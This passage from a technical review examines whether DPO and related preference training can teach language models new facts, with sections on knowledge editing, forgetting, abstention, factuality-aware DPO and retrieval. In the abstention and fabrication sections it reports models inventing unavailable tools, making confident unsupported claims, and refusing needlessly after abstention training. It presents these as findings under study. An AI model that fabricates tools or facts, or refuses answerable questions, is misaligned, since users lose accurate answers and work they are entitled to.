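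Some of Qwen's errors suggest that training changed more than its access to knowledge it already held. On questions about a new fact with a stated period, style-debiased DPO corrected 725 wrong answers but made 1,001 correct answers wrong. In 72% of those 1,001, Qwen gave the answer to a different case.

The theoretical argument does not settle the matter either. Yamamoto and Kawahara point out that the optimum of the RLHF objective stays within a KL divergence of $\Delta r/\beta$ from the reference model, where $\Delta r$ is the gain in average reward. They infer that stored knowledge can change only a little. But with a reward gain of 1 and a β of 0.1, the limit is 10, which their formula converts into a total variation of up to 2.2. Total variation, a measure of the difference between distributions, can never exceed 1, so the bound places no restriction on the change at that setting.

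The evidence for recall is stronger on QuALITY, because the test questions were written separately from the training questions. The prompt asked for reasoning, but the model usually skipped it before preference training. Afterwards, it retold part of the story and then answered. On 443 questions that only the style-debiased version got right, the retelling typically contained the answer. The reverse was true of another 303 questions, and when the model was wrong, it retold the story incorrectly but just as confidently. The retelling may have worked like the extra reasoning in the tests by Calderon and colleagues. If so, starting the earlier model's answers with "Thought process:" might have produced some of the same gain without preference training.

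#### Testing on facts left out of training

A clearer test is to train on some facts and measure recall of others. Jang and colleagues did this with supervised training. They took two copies of the model and first trained one of them on other capitals, written in five forms that included questions and instructions. They then trained both copies identically on the invented capitals. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form neither copy had seen, the copy with the extra training answered 97.7% correctly and the other answered none correctly.

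The facts in the earlier training did not have to be correct. After earlier training that paired countries with the wrong capitals, the model still reached 63.9% on the new ones, and after earlier training on currencies it reached 90.0%. Recall can therefore be trained separately from the facts, at least for simple facts learned in one fixed form.

Adding a fixed vector to the hidden state just before the answer also raised accuracy on the list form from 0% to 92.1%. All the facts here had the same fault, so one change could repair them together, whereas a fixed vector could not correct the answer to the Boardwalk question without spoiling the one about *Parklife*.

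Yang and colleagues ran the closest test of DPO itself on facts from ordinary pretraining. They trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on up to 10,000 questions from each of several datasets, and removed test questions that asked about the same facts as the training questions. For DPO, the chosen answer was the correct one, and the rejected answer was the most common wrong one among 16 samples. No correct answers were rejected, so the problem that style-debiased DPO addresses did not arise. The table averages the gains over the three models and three datasets.

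| Training | Average gain on new facts |
|---|---|
| DPO | 1.0 points |
| Supervised fine-tuning on correct answers | 2.7 points |
| Repeated fine-tuning on the model's own correct answers | 4.3 points |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.1 points |

On a fourth, much harder dataset, where the models began at 4% to 5%, no method helped.

DPO may be able to achieve more than this small gain. Accuracy barely changed even on the training questions, so the run may have changed the model too little, and the description of the method does not include β or the learning rate. The chosen answers also came from the dataset, whereas reinforcement learning rewarded the model's own correct answers. Yang and colleagues did not try DPO with chosen answers sampled from the model, or with new pairs as training progressed.

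After reinforcement learning, one or two samples were as likely to include the right answer as 16 or 32 had been before. With 256 samples each, the original model did nearly as well as the trained one. The original model could therefore already produce most of the answers, and training made them more probable, which is the effect we would expect from better recall.

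## What happens when the model lacks the knowledge?

Reinforcement learning improved recall because the right answers were already among the model's samples. If the model lacks a fact, its samples may not include the right answer. Suppose it gives the right answer a probability of one in a billion. There is then a 99% chance that ten million samples would all be wrong. In that case, every on-policy pair would compare two wrong answers, and no way of labelling the pairs could identify the right one.

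DPO's formula still allows the change. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of about 2.07 multiplies the odds between two answers by a billion, enough to make these two equally likely. To produce that gap, the right answer would need to win only 89% of comparisons. At β = 1, it would have to win a billion comparisons for each one it lost.

The obstacle is therefore getting the right answer, which a person, a database or a larger model has to supply. The small model then has to apply that fact to questions outside the training pairs without losing facts it already had.

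### Supplying the right answer

Closing the gap between the two answers may not be enough, because other wrong answers share the remaining 0.1% of the probability. If each answer is a single token and the logits can move independently, DPO raises the right answer's logit and lowers the wrong one's by equal amounts. When the two become equally likely, each has a probability of only 3%, and the other wrong answers have 94%. If the labels always favour the right answer, further training will eventually lift the right answer above the others. Labels that encode the 89% win rate would stop its probability at 3%.

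In *PretrainRL*, Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) report results that fit this pattern. They trained three base models on questions about mostly obscure facts. For each type of question, they used beam search to find the model's most common wrong answers, then paired five of these with the correct answer. Their method, PretrainRL, adds the ordinary next-token loss on the correct answer to the DPO loss. The table gives accuracy on two sets of questions.

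| Training | PopQA: Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3-8B | Wikidata: Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | Llama 3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.1% | 16.3% | 23.7% | 20.7% | 24.0% | 27.6% |
| DPO alone | 9.7% | 13.1% | 15.7% | 33.8% | 38.5% | 54.4% |
| Next-token loss alone | 30.0% | 38.5% | 13.4% | 37.4% | 31.5% | 53.2% |
| PretrainRL (both) | 37.7% | 48.6% | 50.2% | 46.2% | 47.6% | 64.7% |

DPO alone made all three models worse on PopQA. In Qwen3-4B, it also cut the share of questions with the right answer among 50 beam search candidates from 31.6% to 18.1%. Liu and colleagues explain that when the right answer is very improbable, DPO lowers the probability of the wrong answer further instead of raising that of the right one. DPO alone did help on the Wikidata questions. The combination was best in all six columns, but the next-token results vary so widely that the shared training settings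 may have suited some methods better than others.

Liu and colleagues argue that the models had a latent memory of many of these facts. When asked what Yungay is the capital of, one model ranked the correct answer, "Yungay Province", 29th among its candidates, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. But the question already contains most of that answer, so beam search could have produced it without a stored fact. Training also did more than bring out answers that beam search could find, because it raised Qwen3-4B's PopQA accuracy to 37.7%, while a perfect reordering of the model's 50 candidates would have reached at most 31.6%.

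It is less clear whether the new answers generalise. The main text does not describe a split between training and test questions, so the scores appear to measure recall of answers seen in training. The main experiments include no reworded questions and check for side effects only with general benchmarks. Qwen3-4B's MMLU score barely changed, but its score on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 71.8 to 66.1. Liu and colleagues nevertheless report no noticeable overall decline.

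### Editing individual facts

Research on *knowledge editing*, which changes selected facts in a trained model, tests edited models on both reworded questions and unrelated facts. In *Knowledge Editing in Language Models via Adapted Direct Preference Optimization*, Rozner, Battash and colleagues (2024) adapted DPO for this purpose and called the method KDPO. The trainer supplies a question and the new answer, and the model's current answer becomes the rejected one. Every eight training steps, KDPO queries the model again and makes its latest answer the rejected one, until the model gives the new answer.

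KDPO also changes how the model generates the rejected answer. Suppose the trainer wants the model to answer that Lionel Messi was born in "Milan, Italy". Ordinary DPO would reject "Rosario, Argentina", which could weaken the model's association between Rosario and Argentina. KDPO instead has the model predict each rejected token from the preceding tokens of the new answer. After "Milan", the model predicts "Italy", so that token appears in both answers and drops out of the loss.

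Many of the test edits are false, like this example, so the model is unlikely to have stored them. That makes them a reasonable test of adding information. The researchers applied the edits one after another to a single layer and tested the model at the end. The table gives average scores out of 100 for Llama 3-8B. Edit success covers the original questions and reworded ones. Portability covers what follows from the new fact, including reversed questions. Locality measures how well the model preserves unrelated knowledge.

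| Method | Edits | Edit success | Portability | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KDPO | 100 | 90.2 | 40.9 | 41.7 |
| KDPO | 500 | 87.4 | 47.1 | 35.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning of one layer | 100 | 87.7 | 31.5 | 10.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning of one layer | 500 | 81.8 | 28.4 | 11.4 |

The model still got most of the new facts right after rewording, but fewer than half of their consequences. Locality scores were low, meaning the edits disturbed a lot of unrelated knowledge, though KDPO did much less damage than supervised fine-tuning.

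Ordinary DPO performed about as well as KDPO after 100 edits but worse after 500. Llama 2-7B's average score on three general benchmarks fell from 62.8 to 61.9 after 500 edits with KDPO, and to 58.7 with ordinary DPO. DPO can therefore insert a supplied fact, but the side effects grow with the number of edits.

### A missing language

Sometimes a model lacks much more than a single fact. In *AFRILANGTUTOR*, Belay, Nahin and colleagues (2026) trained models to teach ten African languages to English speakers. Pretraining data for these languages is scarce, so the team built exercises from 194,700 dictionary entries. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a large Google model, wrote the tutoring dialogues for SFT and the chosen answers for DPO. Much smaller models wrote the rejected answers.

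The table gives average scores on chrF++, a version of chrF that also counts short word sequences.

| Model | Before training | DPO alone | SFT alone | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3-8B | 25.5 | 25.9 | 28.5 | 30.0 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.8 | 28.1 | 34.0 | 35.9 |

SFT improved the scores far more than DPO did, and DPO helped more after SFT than on its own. Belay and colleagues conclude that DPO is for aligning preferences, not acquiring knowledge. The results are consistent with that view, but the two methods used different data. SFT used about 37,700 multi-turn dialogues, while DPO used about 31,000 preference pairs. SFT on the chosen answers from those pairs would have been a fairer comparison.

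The scores may also be a weak measure of language ability. The team separated training and test entries at the dictionary stage, so the models could not simply memorise the test words from the exercises, but much of the gain may come from imitating how Gemini writes a lesson. A judge model rated teaching quality and accuracy before and after training, and its ratings rose by 11.4 points for Llama and 6.0 for Gemma. Gemma had the larger gain in ChrF++, however.

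### How new facts can damage old ones

Even when training adds facts, it can make the model worse at recalling others. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, fine-tuned Google's PaLM 2-S on different mixtures of known and unknown facts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly, and its accuracy on other questions fell as it learned them. In their regression, learning unknown facts that made up 10% of the training set lowered that accuracy by about 0.8 percentage points, while learning the same share of known facts raised it by about 0.7.

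Stopping early avoided most of the harm because the model had not yet learned many of the unknown facts. A version trained only on unknown facts answered 95.6% of the best-known test questions correctly at the best stopping point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes through the data.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. As it learned the unknown ones, its accuracy on other facts it had known fell from 93% to 78%. Without unknown facts in the training data, accuracy stayed at about 96%.

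The forgetting seems to come from interference between similar names. When the new facts were about invented places with realistic names, the model began to make mistakes about real places. When the names were random identifiers, it forgot almost nothing, even after learning a million facts. If the model had run out of capacity, the random identifiers should have caused forgetting too. Similar interference might explain why Qwen sometimes gave the answer to a different case after style-debiased DPO.

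Kaplan and colleagues used *self-distillation* to reduce the loss of old facts from about 15 points to 2. They trained the model on known facts for one pass and froze a copy. They then trained the model on all the facts, with a KL penalty for moving away from the copy's token probabilities, similar to the penalty Kishore used for the logit module. Qwen2.5-1.5B still learned nearly as many new facts as it did without self-distillation. Training only the attention layers also protected the old facts, but the model then learned just 1% of the new ones.

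Neither study tested DPO. Gekhman and colleagues suggest that their findings may apply to it but leave the question to future work. DPO also has a reference policy. However, its loss compares only the two answers in each pair, while self-distillation restrains the probability of every possible token at each position. The locality scores for KDPO suggest that DPO's reference alone gives incomplete protection.

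### Training the model to abstain

If the model can't give the right answer, it can still output "I don't know". This is a more realistic target for DPO than the right answer because the model can already write it. On questions the model gets wrong, the trainer marks "I don't know" as preferred over a wrong answer. On questions it gets right, the correct answer should be preferred over "I don't know", or the model may learn to refuse everything.

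The model can still learn to refuse needlessly if it cannot distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Suppose it gets 40% of a group of similar questions right, so abstaining is preferred in 60% of the comparisons. If it was equally likely to answer or abstain before training, the DPO optimum is to abstain 60% of the time at β = 1 and 98% of the time at β = 0.1. At β = 0.1, the model therefore loses nearly all its correct answers.

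*The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested abstention with missing tools instead of missing facts, using a 7-billion-parameter model trained with reinforcement learning to reason and call tools. When a request required an unavailable tool, the model usually invented one. In the paper's DPO pairs, the chosen answer stated that the tool was missing, or used the tool if it was available.

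| Version | Fabrication with no tools | Fabrication with only an irrelevant tool | Score on ordinary tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tool training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| After tool training | 90.2% | 100% | 0.45 |
| With an added instruction | 87.5% | 98.9% | 0.44 |
| With DPO | 55.8% | 71.4% | 0.34 |

DPO made fabrication much less common, though not as rare as before tool training, and lowered the score on ordinary tasks by about a quarter. Yin and colleagues call this trade-off unavoidable, which is a strong conclusion to draw from one DPO result. A different balance between the two kinds of pairs might have preserved more of the model's ability.

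### Preferring accurate answers

Ordinary preference data can reward confident errors. *F-DPO* addresses this by labelling every answer as factual or not. If the chosen answer contains false claims and the rejected one does not, F-DPO swaps them. It also puts more weight on pairs in which only the rejected answer is false. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, use the loss

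$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(m - \lambda\,\Delta h)\big)\right]$$

Here $m$ is the implicit reward gap divided by β, and $\Delta h$ is 1 if only the rejected answer is false and 0 otherwise. With λ = 100, as in the main experiments, and β = 0.1, the gradient weight on a pair with $\Delta h = 1$ would start at almost 1 instead of 0.5 and fall to 0.5 only when $m$ reached 100. F-DPO would therefore keep increasing $m$ on these pairs long after ordinary DPO had almost stopped.

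They trained seven models on 45,000 pairs. The table gives the share of answers to held-out prompts that a judge model, GPT-4o-mini, scored below 5 out of 10 for factual accuracy.

| Model | Before training | DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama 3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
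| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models less accurate. F-DPO did better than ordinary DPO on every model, but still left Gemma 2 2B less accurate than before training. GPT-4o-mini both labelled the training data and scored the results, so F-DPO may partly have taught the models to produce answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. On a sample, its scores agreed fairly well with human ratings, with a correlation of 0.8.

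Chaduvula and colleagues suggest that larger models gain more from F-DPO because they have more knowledge to bring out. If so, F-DPO would mainly help models avoid false claims rather than learn missing facts. They also report that Qwen3-8B, which had the largest drop in errors, became slightly less helpful.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, measured this kind of drawback more fully. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to reason before giving long factual answers. For DPO, they sampled ten answers to each prompt, checked the claims against web searches and preferred the answer with the higher share of supported claims. Such answers tend to be shorter, because leaving out a doubtful claim is easier than getting it right. They therefore kept only pairs of similar length, so that the model would not simply learn to write less.

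| Training | Share of claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | – |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The answers did not lose detail after DPO, but a judge model usually preferred the original model's answers. Reinforcement learning also rewarded answers that a judge preferred to the original model's, which probably explains its higher win rate. Without that reward, it also produced less relevant answers. In an early run, the model described Leon Wildes as an immigration attorney and then listed general facts about immigration law. Chen and colleagues did not report a DPO run with pairs selected for relevance as well as accuracy, so the low win rate may come from the pairs rather than from DPO itself.

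### Continued pretraining

A trainer can add many facts to the weights by continuing pretraining on text that contains them. The next-token results from Liu and colleagues give some idea of the possible gains, although they trained on questions followed by answers. Accuracy on PopQA more than doubled in both Qwen models but fell by ten points in Llama 3-8B.

The experiments with invented capitals suggest that the text may need to state each fact in several ways. The training can also damage other abilities, as it damaged arithmetic in the style-debiased DPO experiments. Self-distillation might reduce this damage, but Kaplan and colleagues tested it on short questions and general instructions, not on long documents.

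### Keeping the facts outside the model

*Retrieval* supplies knowledge without changing the model's weights. Software searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt, so the model only has to read and use them. Updating a fact means replacing a passage instead of retraining the model.

In *Evolve*, Hovagimian (2026) tested a version for a 2-billion-parameter model. If the collection has nothing close enough to the question, a larger teacher model writes a short article on the topic, and the system stores it for later questions. On 750 questions from three sets, accuracy rose from 20–33% to 60–84%. Reusing stored articles cut calls to the teacher by more than half.

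The system searches for articles on every factual question, rather than relying on the small model to determine when a search is needed. Hovagimian found that the model gave confident wrong answers to 28% of a sample of MMLU questions, so its confidence would be a poor guide. The main drawback is that the system depends on the teacher to cover new topics, and the teacher's mistakes can enter the collection. Limiting the small model to the retrieved text also slightly reduced its accuracy on familiar material.

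Retrieved text often covers only part of a question, and the model may fill the gaps with guesses. In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) studied this in a November 2026 pilot with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model. Each question had three parts, and the reference material covered one, two or all of them. Across 30 cases with five samples each, the model made unsupported claims about 90% of the uncovered parts. The rate fell to 6% when he added one instruction telling the model to use only the material and to say when it did not cover something.

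The instruction also increased needless withholding, from 1% to 7% of the covered parts. Mohammadi wrote all the cases himself, and the exact rates depend on the judge. When a stronger model judged the answers, unsupported claims fell from 93% to 9%. A similar instruction had barely helped the tool-using model that Yin and colleagues tested, possibly because reinforcement learning had so strongly encouraged it to call tools.

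Even with the instruction, the model sometimes made the material sound more certain than it was. For example, it might turn a statement that many job sites prohibit bots into a flat "no". The first judge found unsupported additions like this in 8% of the covered parts, and the stronger judge found them in 19%.
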